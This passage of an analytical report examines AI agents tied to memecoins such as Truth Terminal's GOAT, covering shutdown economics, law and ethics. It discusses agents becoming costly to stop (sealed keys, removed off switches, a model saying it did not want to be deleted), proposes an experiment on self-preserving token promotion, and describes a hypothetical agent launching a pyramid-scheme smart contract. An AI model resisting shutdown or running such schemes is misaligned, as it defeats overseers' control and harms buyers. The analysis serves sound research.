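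Truth Terminal ranks lowest in this scheme because it cannot post without Ayrey, even though its wallet once held a fortune. Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved quickly since then, so this figure is a poor guide to late 2026.

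An agent with a popular token may need neither paid work nor an operator, because holders' enthusiasm could provide its income. Qu and colleagues cite one system that can run for about a dollar an hour, or $8,760 a year. Truth Terminal's wallet held more than $500,000 about a week after the bot endorsed GOAT. That would have been enough to run such a system for 57 years, if the bot could have sold its tokens at their listed prices.

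It also gives operators a reason to remove the off switch. In the stopping-risk model, if a tenth of a token's value survives the agent's end, cutting the monthly chance of stopping from 5 to 1 per cent lowers the growth that holders need from 5.8 to 1.9 per cent a month. Holders should therefore be willing to pay more for the token today, so an operator who owns some of it can profit from giving up control at launch, before anyone knows whether the agent will do harm. If it does, no operator can then compare bH with C and decide whether to stop it.

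The technology is still immature. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Web 4.0* that only 2 of 13 proposed standards for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain had been finalized, although developers often use standards before they are final.

Sealed hardware also cannot prevent X from suspending an account. A suspended agent might keep its wallet and run for years, but its token might lose most of its value because nobody could read what the agent wrote.

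### Harm that continues after a shutdown

Switching off an agent may not undo what it has already set up. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that cryptocurrency and smart contracts make some of the harm from agents unusually hard to stop or reverse. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. Once a smart contract is published, usually nobody can alter it, not even its author.

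In Marino and Juels's main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. They identify three problems. The first, autonomy, is that no bank or government can easily halt or reverse the payments. The second, anonymity, is that blockchain addresses don't carry names, so investigators may struggle to trace the scheme to the agent. The third, automaticity, is that the contract pays out by itself, so strangers will deal with the agent without having to trust it. The pyramid scheme could keep taking people's money after the operator had switched the agent off.

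This changes the calculation because H includes only the harm that stopping would prevent. Suppose $2 million of the $5 million in harm in the example would occur anyway, through contracts that the agent has already published. Stopping now prevents $3 million, and the operator compares $0.3 million with $2 million. Each month of delay may make more of the harm impossible to prevent, so a reluctant operator's reasons for stopping get weaker as the damage builds up.

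Marino and Juels's case is partly hypothetical, and their real examples are mostly accidents and thefts. In one, an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. They also concede that blockchains are easier to control than their main argument implies. Exchanges can identify customers when they convert crypto into ordinary money, the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, and some smart contracts include a way to halt them. Most of their proposals depend on controls like these. They recommend testing agents before giving them wallets, limiting what they can spend, requiring a human signature for some payments and building kill switches into the contracts that agents publish.

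An ordinary memecoin is a milder case of the same problem. If Truth Terminal stopped posting, people could still trade GOAT, and promoters could still use the agent's old posts to sell the coin to newcomers, but the agent would no longer add to the harm.

### What an agent's appeals are evidence of

What an agent writes may also affect the decision to keep it running. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him, "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness", to do things on its behalf. The model also drew a $50,000 grant from Andreessen, and a more dramatic version of that story soon spread. The Daily Dot quoted a viral post claiming that Andreessen had sent the money to help the bot "escape into the wild", which promoted GOAT better than describing the grant as a hardware budget would have.

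According to Ayrey, when he first turned the model on, it said it did not want to be deleted and felt sad when he switched it off. Concluding from this that the bot was protecting itself would treat three separate claims as one.

An agent benefits if the losses from stopping it lead its operator to run it for longer, whether or not anyone intends this. Strangers created and bought GOAT, and the bot would have benefited if their money had made Ayrey reluctant to switch the bot off. Over time, such agents would make up a growing share of those still running, because operators would abandon the others sooner.

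Showing that an agent is designed to be costly to stop requires evidence of its builders' intent, such as a developer's plans or features with no other plausible purpose. The sealed keys of the agents on Spore.fun come fairly close to such evidence, although they also protect the agents' money from thieves. A token that a stranger launches is not evidence of the operator's intent.

To show that an agent deliberately makes itself harder to stop, researchers would need to test why it promotes its token. They could tell a model in half of the trials that its operator would keep it running if enough people bought the token, and in the other half that sales would make no difference. The claim would become credible if the model promoted the token more only when sales would keep it running, and switched to another method when promotion stopped working. The meme experiment by Sakib and colleagues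 comes closest to this test, but its models chose harmful memes even more often when they had no stake of their own.

Ayrey's report supports none of these claims by itself. He doesn't say that the remark about deletion made him keep the model running, which would be needed to show a benefit, or that he trained the model to make such appeals. The remark alone doesn't show that the model was seeking anything. Ayrey had trained it on his own conversations and asked it to talk the way he did, and a model can write a sad line about being switched off as part of a character. He calls such models "really good simulations of people" and warns against assuming that they have a soul.

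Other agents have produced a lot of similar text. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 122,438 posts from the first days of Moltbook, the website where AI bots talk to each other. They sorted the English titles into 150 topics and found that identity and consciousness were among the main themes. They attribute this talk of selfhood to agents keeping up a coherent story and carrying out their tasks. Sorting titles can't show why a theme is common, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. Steinberger also pointed out, in his conversation with Fridman, that nobody knows how many Moltbook posts came from humans telling their agents what to write.

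If an agent's post about not wanting to die brings in $100,000 from new buyers, it raises the price of the operator's tokens whether the model meant it, a human requested it or it was a joke. The post may also bring more complaints if the operator later stops the agent.

### People who gain when an agent stops

Some holders would want a harmful agent to stop, because holders are often its most loyal followers and are likely to be among the first to click on a scam it recommends. A scandal could also cost them more than a shutdown would. If they expect a token to keep half its value after a prompt shutdown but only a tenth after months of bad publicity, they should prefer the shutdown. There seems to be no record of holders campaigning to switch off their own agent, perhaps because most of them find it easier to sell their tokens than to organise.

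Short sellers, who bet that a price will fall, gain directly from a shutdown that lowers a token's price. Someone with a $1 million bet against a token makes about $900,000, before costs, if it loses nine-tenths of its value. Such bets are easy to place on GOAT because it has a large market in perpetual futures. Short sellers therefore have a reason to look for and publish evidence that an agent is doing harm, which would put pressure on the operator to stop it. But they profit just as much if a harmless agent stops, or if traders believe a false report like the one that Vitalik Buterin had died.

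Platforms can silence an agent without the operator's consent. X's suspension of the bot Explain This Bob took effect regardless of what the bot's operator and BOB's holders stood to lose. A platform that owns none of the token avoids the operator's main private cost, so it may act when the operator would not. But it loses traffic when it suspends a popular agent, and it may tolerate harm that happens elsewhere, such as scams that take people's money on another website. X can also suspend an account for reasons unrelated to harm, as Eliza Labs alleged in its lawsuit.

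## What the law requires of an operator who stops

Neither American nor EU law has a general rule requiring an operator to keep an AI agent posting because other people have bought a token named after it. But an operator who stops may have to meet conditions, such as giving notice or refunding unused subscriptions, and can be penalized for false statements they made while the agent was running. Holders' chances in court therefore depend mostly on what the operator promised, sold and knew.

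### Whether an agent's token is a security

In the United States, anyone who sells a security must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. Shares and bonds are securities by definition, but a token usually counts only if people buy it as part of an "investment contract". The test for an investment contract comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* The Howey company sold visitors to Florida narrow strips of an orange grove, and most buyers also hired a related company to tend the trees and sell the fruit. The Court held that this arrangement was an investment contract because the buyers expected profits from other people's work.

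The test is now whether people put money into an enterprise and reasonably expect profits from others' entrepreneurial or managerial efforts. Those efforts must be the "undeniably significant ones" that decide whether the enterprise succeeds.

An agent's posting seems to fit this part of the test well. GOAT's holders could buy, sell and joke about the coin, but they could not write as Truth Terminal. If the coin would have lost most of its value had the bot stopped posting in autumn 2024, the bot's posts were significant by any ordinary standard.

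The SEC's staff took a different view of memecoins in general. Their *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, published on 27 February 2025 according to Kimpel's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Meme Coins*, compares them to collectibles, whose value comes from speculation and market sentiment. The staff concluded that buying a memecoin is not an investment contract because promoters do not pool buyers' money to develop the coin or a related business, and do not take on managerial work from which buyers could expect a profit. A footnote adds that promoters who mainly hype a coin on social media and get it listed on exchanges probably do not meet the "efforts of others" requirement.

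That footnote is a serious obstacle for holders of an agent token, because an operator can describe almost everything the agent does as hype. Holders could reply that hype normally advertises something else, while the agent's posts are the thing they were paying for. That is reasonable as economics, but it doesn't show that there was an enterprise. A court that asked what the price depended on would probably find the posting significant, but it might still find that nobody had undertaken to run a business for the buyers.

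The statement has no legal force, and the staff excluded products labeled memecoins only to avoid the law. They also warned that other federal and state laws against fraud still apply.

#### The 2026 interpretation

In March 2026 the SEC itself issued an interpretation, together with guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives and polices fraud in commodity markets. The interpretation took effect on 23 March (SEC and CFTC, 2026). It sorts crypto assets into five categories and places memecoins among "digital collectibles", which are not securities (DLA Piper, *SEC and CFTC issue interpretive release on crypto*, 2026).

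But someone can still sell a collectible as part of an investment contract. Chapman's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Interpretation on Crypto Assets* (2026) describes the issuer's promises as the deciding factor, whatever the token's technology. This test helps operators who never issued a token and hurts projects that sold one with a list of plans.

Under the SEC's interpretation, an issuer may still be engaged in a securities offering until it has either completed the managerial efforts associated with the token or publicly abandoned them, according to Proskauer's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets*. An issuer who stops without announcing it may therefore remain subject to securities law for longer than one who announces the end. An announcement wouldn't cancel liability for earlier sales or lies, however. The most prominent remaining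 uncertainty, according to Davis Polk's *SEC begins to clarify application of federal securities laws to crypto*, is when and for how long a token remains subject to an investment contract.

Judges may disagree with all of this. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Crypto Assets Superseding 2019 Staff Framework*, the SEC's interpretation does not bind courts and creates no new law or safe harbour.

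Congress has not settled the matter. The Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC according to the type of asset and its stage of development, as summarised in Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. The Senate failed to advance the bill in a procedural vote on 15 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026).

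On 18 August, the SEC proposed two exemptions from registration, one for offerings of up to $5 million over four years and another for offerings of up to $75 million, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). The exemptions would make it easier to sell a token with promises attached. In late November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures that they believe would weaken investor protection (Ishtiaque, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*, 2026).

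#### GOAT and ai16z under the Howey test

| Question | GOAT | ai16z |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued the token? | An anonymous stranger | The project |
| Was there a common enterprise? | None that buyers' money paid for | An investment fund, according to its promoters |
| Who promised to do work? | Nobody, as far as the public record shows | The developers, on behalf of an AI fund manager |
| Where would profits come from? | Other traders' interest in the bot | The fund's investments and, later, its software |

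GOAT is therefore a weak candidate for an investment contract. *Howey* allows the effort to come from a third party, so GOAT isn't ruled out just because Ayrey didn't issue it. But the buyers' money went to the bonding curve and to earlier traders, and Ayrey did not offer to manage anything for them.

The Dogecoin litigation is the closest comparison, since Elon Musk also praised a memecoin he had not created. Buyers sued him in June 2022 and accused him of insider trading. According to Baker McKenzie's *Dogecoin Buyers Drop the Appeal of Their Case Against Elon Musk* (2024), a federal judge in New York dismissed their fourth amended complaint in August 2024, without permission to try again, and the buyers later dropped their appeal. The judge regarded Musk's remarks about Dogecoin's future as puffery, meaning boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, and most of what Truth Terminal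 wrote about Goatseus Maximus was even vaguer.

Another New York ruling makes it harder to hold someone liable for a stranger's token. The Block's *Uniswap wins full dismissal in long-running scam token class action* reports that a judge dismissed the remaining claims against the developer of Uniswap, a crypto exchange on which unidentified people had sold scam tokens. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses 'Scam Token' State Law Claims* dates the decision to 2 March 2026. The comparison with Ayrey is limited because Uniswap's developer supplied trading software, while Ayrey approved a post endorsing a particular coin.

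The case against ai16z is much stronger. It presented itself as a fund and issued its own token, and buyers had reason to expect profits from its investments. The developers could have replied that holders voted on investments and so relied partly on their own efforts. The SEC rejected a similar defence in its 2017 report on The DAO, an earlier blockchain investment fund, because the votes gave holders little real control.

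They might also have argued that an AI isn't one of the "others" whose efforts count. That defence would be awkward, since people built the agent, chose its instructions and could switch it off. It would fail if people were also making the agent's decisions, as critics alleged.

Even if ai16z had been ruled a security, nobody would have been required to keep the agent running. Listed companies, whose shares are securities, can still close divisions or go out of business. Securities law can make the seller of an unregistered security return the buyers' money, and it can punish lies and insider trading, but buyers generally have only one year to sue over a failure to register. Someone who bought in October 2024 was too late to bring such a claim by April 2026, when holders sued Eliza Labs.

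### The lawsuits against Eliza Labs and Zerebro's founders

Two proposed class actions from 2026 show what token holders argue in court. Burwick Law filed both in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Neither includes a claim under federal securities law, perhaps because the lawyers did not want the cases to depend on *Howey*.

Jonathan Beckwith, a Canadian who had bought Zerebro's token, sued the project's founders, Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes, on 9 February. In *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), he alleges that they sold the token as the currency of a working AI business with three products. One was the agent, which they described as autonomous, "jailbroken" (free of the usual safety limits) and able to remember past interactions. The others were ZerePy, a software kit for building similar agents, and Zentients, a website where anyone could launch one.

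Beckwith claims that none of these existed in usable form. He also alleges that the founders secretly controlled much of the token supply, which had cost them nothing, and used a network of wallets to make trading look busy while they sold to the public. He says Yu's staged death was meant to divert attention from all this.

An account called Zerebro did post, and Yu had written a paper about how it worked, so the allegation that no functioning agent existed is probably too broad if it means that nothing was posting. Beckwith's narrower allegation, that the agent was not autonomous in the way the founders claimed, is more plausible and easier to test. The complaint reproduces a December 2024 post in which Yu linked to ZerePy's code, so a court could examine whether it was a real product or, as Beckwith alleges, little more than placeholder files.

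Gorka Pikabea, who lives in Spain, sued Eliza Labs, Shaw Walters and others in April. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* gives the date as 20 April, and Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* gives it as 21 April. Pikabea alleged that the defendants had used Andreessen Horowitz's reputation without permission and that humans operated the supposedly autonomous fund manager. He also objected that exchanging old tokens for new ones had diluted holders' stakes.

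| Legal claim | Zerebro | Eliza Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices and false advertising, New York | Yes | Yes |
| Unfair competition and false advertising, California | No | Yes |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud | Yes | No |
| Breach of contract | Yes | No |
| Unjust enrichment | Yes | Yes |

Nearly all these claims concern what the defendants said, hid or gained. Beckwith's contract claim comes closest to asserting a duty to keep an agent running. He argues that the white paper, the website and the founders' public statements formed an agreement with buyers, and that the founders broke it by failing to deliver, among other things, an agent with the promised abilities. But he complains that the agent never worked as described, not that it stopped. The orders he requests include corrections on the project's social media accounts, a notice to buyers and a full list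 of the founders' wallets, but none would make anyone restart Zerebro.

The New York consumer claims could be expensive even where holders lost little. State law sets minimum damages of $50 for a deceptive practice and $500 for false advertising, and Beckwith seeks statutory damages where the law allows them. The median wallet that held Zerebro's token lost 19 cents. If a court awarded $500 each to 1,000 New York buyers who had lost that amount, the founders would owe $500,000 for about $190 in losses. The buyers would first have to show that false advertising had injured them.

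Beckwith also alleges that when buyers asked about the missing products, the founders described the delays as research and asked for patience while continuing to sell from their wallets. This matters to an operator who is thinking of stopping, because a wrong prediction is not usually fraud, but a promise the speaker doesn't intend to keep can be. "We'll be here for years" may be harmless in an agent's first month, but if the operator has already decided to close the agent, the same statement could support a fraud claim from anyone who bought or held because of it.

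#### How the Eliza case ended

The Eliza case produced no ruling on whether any of this was unlawful. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the company could not afford to fight it, according to The Block. He said the team had settled with a group of holders by giving them the remaining treasury and other available funds.

A private settlement sets no precedent because it contains no judge's reasons for deciding the dispute. The defendants may have paid because they expected to lose, or because they could not afford a defence. Even if Pikabea had won at trial, the decision would have had limited authority, since one federal trial judge's decision does not bind another. No court appears to have ruled on Beckwith's claims either.

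The settlement may also have left other holders worse off. A settlement that binds a whole class needs a judge's approval. If this one covered only the people who agreed to it, everyone else kept their legal claims, but the money that might have paid those claims was gone.

### Promises to keep the agent running

A holder without a contract might rely on promissory estoppel, a rule that can make a promise binding because someone reasonably acted on it. American courts generally ask whether the speaker should have expected others to act on the promise, whether the promise did lead the holder to act, and whether injustice can be avoided only by enforcing it.

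*Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co.*, which a Missouri appeal court decided in 1959, is the leading example of a promise to keep something going. A drug company promised Anna Feinberg, who had worked there for 37 years, $200 a month for life whenever she chose to retire. She retired about eighteen months later. In 1956, under new management, the company cut the payments to $100. The court held the company to its original promise because she had relied on it when she gave up a paid job.

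Most token holders could not meet this standard. Feinberg's employer made its promise in a formal resolution that named her and stated the amount and duration of the pension. Ayrey does not seem to have promised GOAT's holders anything comparable. Buying a volatile coin because of a vague assurance is also less reasonable than retiring because of a promised pension. Holders would have a stronger case if an operator wrote that the agent would post every day until the end of 2027, knowing that people were buying the token for that reason.

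The agent might make the promise itself. In a related case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The decision does not bind courts in the United States or the EU, but an operator who approves each post, as Ayrey does, would find it especially hard to disown a post. He could argue more convincingly that nobody should take a joke prophet's vow to post forever as a business commitment.

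Courts can also limit the remedy to what a person lost by relying on the promise. A holder who paid $2,000 for tokens and sold them for $300 after the shutdown would then get at most $1,700, even if the tokens had been worth more in between. The holder would have to show that they bought the tokens because of the promise.

A business partner with a signed contract is in a much better position. If the owner of a character such as Lil Miquela agreed to a year-long advertising campaign and withdrew after three months, the advertiser could claim damages. But American courts rarely order someone to keep providing a creative service, partly because they would have to supervise its quality, so the owner could usually stop and pay damages instead.

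### Losses without a contract or a promise

A holder might instead argue that the operator was careless, for instance by switching the agent off overnight when it could have given a month's notice at no expense. The main obstacle is that negligence law gives little protection against purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property.

In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), New York's highest court rejected a delicatessen's claim for lost income because the shop had suffered no physical damage. Part of a wall had fallen from an office tower on Madison Avenue, and the city closed the surrounding blocks. The delicatessen, half a block away, stayed shut for five weeks, and its owner sued the people responsible for the tower. The court saw no fair way to compensate this business without also compensating countless others that had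 lost trade, along with their suppliers and employees.

Token holders face the same difficulty. If Ayrey owed a duty of care to everyone whose finances depended on Truth Terminal, it would be hard to exclude traders in perpetual futures, lenders who accepted GOAT as security, or people who sold merchandise. Any of them could have entered the market without telling him.

Fraud is an exception to the rule because the defendant deceived people deliberately. A claim for negligent misrepresentation can also succeed, but New York courts generally require a close relationship between the person giving information and the person relying on it. A post to 250,000 strangers is unlikely to create that relationship, though paid updates to a small group of large investors might.

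German law generally does not compensate purely economic loss caused by carelessness, although it allows claims for intentional harm that offends good morals. French law has no such general exclusion, but a token holder would still have to prove fault and a direct link between the shutdown and a definite loss. Fault would be difficult to prove because the holder would have to show why it was wrong for an operator to end a free social media account.

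### The right to discontinue

Operators can reduce the risk of lawsuits by stating in their terms of service that they may end the service at any time. This makes it harder for a customer to argue that the operator promised to continue. But the terms bind only people who agreed to them. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce software terms that users could have seen only by scrolling below the download button. Someone who buys an agent's token from a liquidity pool may never visit the operator's website. If that buyer sued, a warning in the agent's profile would help the operator mainly as evidence that relying on future posts was unreasonable.

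Paying customers have more protection in the EU. Under the directive on unfair contract terms, courts may strike out a term that lets a business end an open-ended consumer contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds. They may also strike out a term that lets a business cancel and keep money for services it hasn't yet provided. A company that closed a paid AI companion could therefore have to give notice and refund the unused part of an annual subscription. These rules protect the customers of a service and would not help someone who bought a token from a stranger.

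#### The dispute over closed online games

Players of online games have asked for stronger legal duties on operators who stop. In 2024 the publisher Ubisoft shut down the servers for *The Crew*, a racing game from 2014. The game needed those servers even for solo play, so copies people had paid for stopped working. The YouTuber Ross Scott started the Stop Killing Games campaign in response. Two Californian players also sued Ubisoft, which answered that they had bought a limited licence to use the game and did not own it.

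The campaign's supporters used an EU citizens' initiative, which the European Commission must consider if it gets a million signatures. Organisers submitted about 1.3 million valid signatures in January 2026. They asked for a law that would require publishers to leave games playable when support ends, for example by letting players run their own servers. The industry group Video Games Europe objected that private servers would lack the publishers' protections against illegal content and that the requirement would make online games much more expensive to develop.

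The Commission must answer a successful initiative and give reasons, but it doesn't have to propose a law. Its deadline for answering this one was late July 2026. A law proposed then would still have needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which normally takes well over a year, so the initiative was very unlikely to create a binding duty by December 2026.

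The campaigners don't expect publishers to run servers or pay for a game forever. An equivalent rule for AI agents might require an operator to release the model and let others run it. This could help users of a private companion a great deal, because a working copy might preserve most of what they valued. It would help a token's holders less, because they need a large audience to keep following one recognised account, and private copies would not provide that.

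Since January 2025, California has required sellers of digital goods to tell buyers when they are getting a licence that the seller can revoke. The seller can still end access, but a buyer is less likely to be surprised.

### EU rules on crypto assets

The EU also regulates tokens mainly through disclosure. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to ordinary tokens since 30 December 2024 and does not use the *Howey* test. A person who offers a token to the public, or asks an exchange to list it, must usually publish a white paper describing the project, the rights that come with the token and the risks. Small offers are exempt, including those that raise no more than €1 million in a year.

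Two of the white-paper rules matter when a project ends. If a token is meant to give access to a product or service, its white paper must warn that holders may be unable to use the token that way, especially if the project fails or closes. The people responsible for the white paper must also update it when a significant new fact could change how buyers assess the token. A decision to shut down the agent at the centre of the project would almost certainly be such a fact.

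MiCA goes further for tokens that trade on an exchange or for which someone has applied for a listing. Issuers and offerors must publish, as soon as possible, any inside information that directly concerns them. Inside information is precise, not yet public and likely to affect the price significantly. Issuers and offerors may delay publication only if publishing immediately would probably harm their legitimate interests, the delay would not mislead the public, and they can keep the information secret. This is the clearest condition that either legal system places on stopping. A project like ai16z could close, but it could not lawfully keep a firm decision to close secret while holders continued to trade, unless it met the conditions for a delay.

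These rules are hard to apply to GOAT because its issuer is anonymous. When an exchange lists such a token on its own initiative, MiCA makes the exchange responsible for the white paper, and exchanges have until the end of 2027 to provide one for tokens they listed before the rules took effect. Ayrey did not issue GOAT, so unless he had offered it to the public or asked for a listing, the duty to announce a shutdown would not apply to him. The ban on insider dealing could still apply, because it covers anyone who trades on information they know, or should know, is inside information.

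### Trading before the announcement

An operator who simply stops can raise good defences, namely that there was no promise, no contract and no general duty to protect strangers from economic loss. Selling tokens before announcing the shutdown weakens these defences. The sale is evidence of intent, a court can order the operator to give up the profit, and in some circumstances the sale is a crime.

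It also makes the harm much easier to measure. Suppose the operator owns 10 million tokens in addition to those in the earlier pool, which holds $1 million and 10 million tokens. If the operator sells after other holders have sold 90 million tokens following the announcement, it receives about $9,100. If it sells before the announcement, it receives $500,000, and the other holders get about $409,000 for their 90 million tokens instead of $900,000. The operator's extra $491,000 comes entirely from them. In an ordinary shutdown, holders would have to argue about how much of the price drop the silence caused, but here the amount can be calculated from the pool's formula.

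If the token trades on an exchange that MiCA covers, the planned shutdown is probably inside information under EU law, and the operator may not trade on it, wherever the operator lives. Tokens that trade only in fully decentralised liquidity pools may fall outside these rules.

In the United States, an operator's duties depend on the token and on the operator's relationship with its holders. If the token is a security, company insiders must generally disclose important information or refrain from trading. If it isn't, prosecutors can charge wire fraud, as they did against Ishan Wahi, a manager at the exchange Coinbase who told his brother and a friend which tokens it was about to list. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two years in prison in 2023. The CFTC's powers against fraud and manipulation may also cover memecoins, according to Mondaq's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*.

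Wahi, however, misused information that belonged to his employer. An operator who sells before closing their own agent is trading on their own information, which commodity traders may often do legally. If the operator never issued the token and owes its holders no special duty, selling without disclosing the planned closure may not be fraud in the United States. The case against the operator would be stronger if they had misled people, for example by announcing next year's plans while selling.

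Ayrey said publicly that trading GOAT on inside knowledge would go against his integrity. That was responsible, but it would also make a secret sale before a shutdown look more deceptive, because holders could argue that they had believed him.

Such sales are hard to hide because blockchains keep a permanent public record. According to ClaimDepot, Pikabea's complaint cites a wallet linked to an ai16z partner known as "Logan", which allegedly sold just before an announcement by Walters in November 2024. Analysts still have to prove who controlled a wallet and what that person knew. In August 2026, Walters avoided the most obvious suspicion by saying that he owned none of the token he was declaring dead, The Defiant reported.

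An operator who owns no tokens could still be tempted to profit from the announcement by using perpetual futures to bet that the price will fall. The CFTC has firmer authority over derivatives than over the coin itself, so a hidden bet like this could be easier to prosecute than a sale of the tokens.

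## Whether encouraging people to buy creates a moral duty to continue

Ayrey could probably stop Truth Terminal without breaking the law and still treat GOAT's holders badly. People have many moral duties that no court enforces, and an operator's duty to keep an agent running could be one of them. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The operator let the agent encourage people to rely on its continuing to post.
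2. The operator could foresee that people would rely on it.
3. Stopping would cause those people a loss.
4. Anyone who knowingly invites others to rely on something must not defeat that reliance without sufficient reason.

If all four are true, the operator owes holders more posts unless there is a sufficient reason to stop.

### What the operator encouraged, foresaw and caused

Encouraging people to buy a token differs from encouraging them to count on future posts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), some philosophers understand a promise as an invitation to rely on someone, which means planning around what that person will do. An agent that writes "we'll post every day in 2027" invites people to plan around its posts. Most of what agents write about their tokens is closer to "this coin is hilarious", which encourages people to buy but doesn't invite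 them to rely on future posts.

Followers may still infer that the posts will continue. Even if nobody had said so, someone who knew that Truth Terminal's wallet held GOAT could reasonably expect more posts, because the project had money at stake.

"The model wrote the posts" is a poor excuse for Ayrey, who approved the endorsement, and a worse one for an operator who told the agent to sell. *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics* (2025) reproduces standing instructions for a set of crypto agents, which tell each one to trade, manage its social media presence and "launch your own token". Anyone who gives an agent those instructions has invited the resulting purchases, whether or not they read the posts.

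Foreseeing that people will rely on the bot is, alone, a weak basis for a duty to continue. GOAT's price soared within days of the bot's first post about it, so Ayrey, the operator, could see that people were buying because of the bot. But a cinema's owner can also foresee that closing will lose the café next door some customers, and closing does not wrong the café. The legal theorist Stephen Smith makes a similar point about promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* summarises his view that reliance can create an obligation only if the person was entitled to rely.

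A claim that stopping causes a loss should include the amount. Suppose a holder pays $2,000 for tokens after an endorsement. If the tokens would sell for $800 when the operator decides to stop and $300 after the announcement, stopping has cost the holder $500. But if the endorsement was misleading, the operator may be responsible for the full $1,700 loss, because the holder would still have the $2,000 without the endorsement. The larger complaint is then about the encouragement, and more posts would not make up for it.

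### Scanlon's four principles

The last premise is ambiguous because there are several ways to respect someone's reliance. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished them in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He tests a principle by comparing the burden it would place on those who must follow it with the burden others would bear without it.

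| Principle | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (M) | A person could get someone to act by raising an expectation they don't intend to meet, and could foresee a significant loss | Not doing so without a special justification |
| Due care (D) | Others would lose significantly by relying on a false expectation | Taking care not to create that expectation, if it would be a reasonable one |
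| Loss prevention (L) | A person has already created such an expectation, deliberately or carelessly | Taking reasonable steps to prevent the loss |
| Fidelity (F) | A person deliberately assures someone who wants the assurance, and both know this | Doing what they said, unless the other person consents or there is a special justification |

Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, points out that only the fidelity principle requires people to do what they said they would. The other principles let them give a warning or pay compensation instead. An operator who carelessly implied that an agent would post for years could therefore satisfy those principles by correcting the impression in time or covering the loss.

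Warnings work less well for tokens than for most plans. If I tell you on Monday that I can't drive you to the airport on Friday, you can book a taxi, and nobody is worse off. If an operator tells holders that the agent will stop in a month, the ones who sell first take most of the money in the liquidity pool. The warning protects people who haven't bought yet, but existing holders as a group will still lose money unless they are compensated or the agent keeps posting.

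Scanlon argues that speakers must sometimes do what they said they would, because people value assurance even when they don't act on it. In one example, a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently without the promise, so he loses nothing by relying on it, but you would still wrong him by telling the story. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains that such a person wants peace of mind, but mainly wants the promised outcome. Scanlon considers the burden on the speaker slight, since anyone can avoid the obligation by adding that they may change their mind.

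Adding those words may not be enough in a market where people don't take disclaimers seriously. White discusses a lawsuit by Sun, who had bought tokens from World Liberty, a crypto project linked to the Trump family. The project had stated that the tokens were not investments. Sun admitted he read this as a formality to avoid securities law, and claimed that every buyer knew the tokens were expected to become tradable. White thinks Sun is being selective in treating only some of the project's statements as binding. Still, if an agent talks every day about its plans for the next decade, a line in its profile saying it might stop will change few buyers' expectations.

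### Reassurance without a promise

In *Limited Assurance*, Lewinsohn (2021) argues that Scanlon's fidelity principle mistakenly covers more than promises. In Lewinsohn's main example, Jacob is finishing high school while his country is at war, and his father is losing sleep worrying that he might enlist. Jacob does not promise to stay at home, but he reassures his father by sincerely explaining that he objects to the war, has recurring shin splints and plans to go to university with the love of his life. Then the relationship ends, a close friend dies in battle, and Jacob decides to enlist.

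Jacob deliberately gave his father an assurance his father wanted, and both know this, so he appears to meet Scanlon's conditions. Yet Lewinsohn thinks Jacob does not owe it to his father to stay, though he would if he had promised to. A defender of Scanlon could say that Jacob led his father to expect him to stay only while his reasons for staying lasted. Lewinsohn replies that the same reasoning would make promises worthless. A promise reassures people only if they assume the speaker will keep it, so a promisor would be bound "unless he does not keep his promise".

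Operators tend to reassure holders much as Jacob reassured his father. An operator who says "I love this project, and I own a million of the tokens" gives holders reasons to expect more posts without committing to make them. If the price collapses and the operator loses interest, those reasons are gone, and on Lewinsohn's view no duty to continue remains.

The example is convincing about performance, but Jacob's father spent no money, and Jacob made none from his father's trust in him. An operator who reassures holders to keep them buying does profit from their belief. That is a good reason to require the operator to warn or repay them when the plans change, but it doesn't turn the reassurance into a promise.

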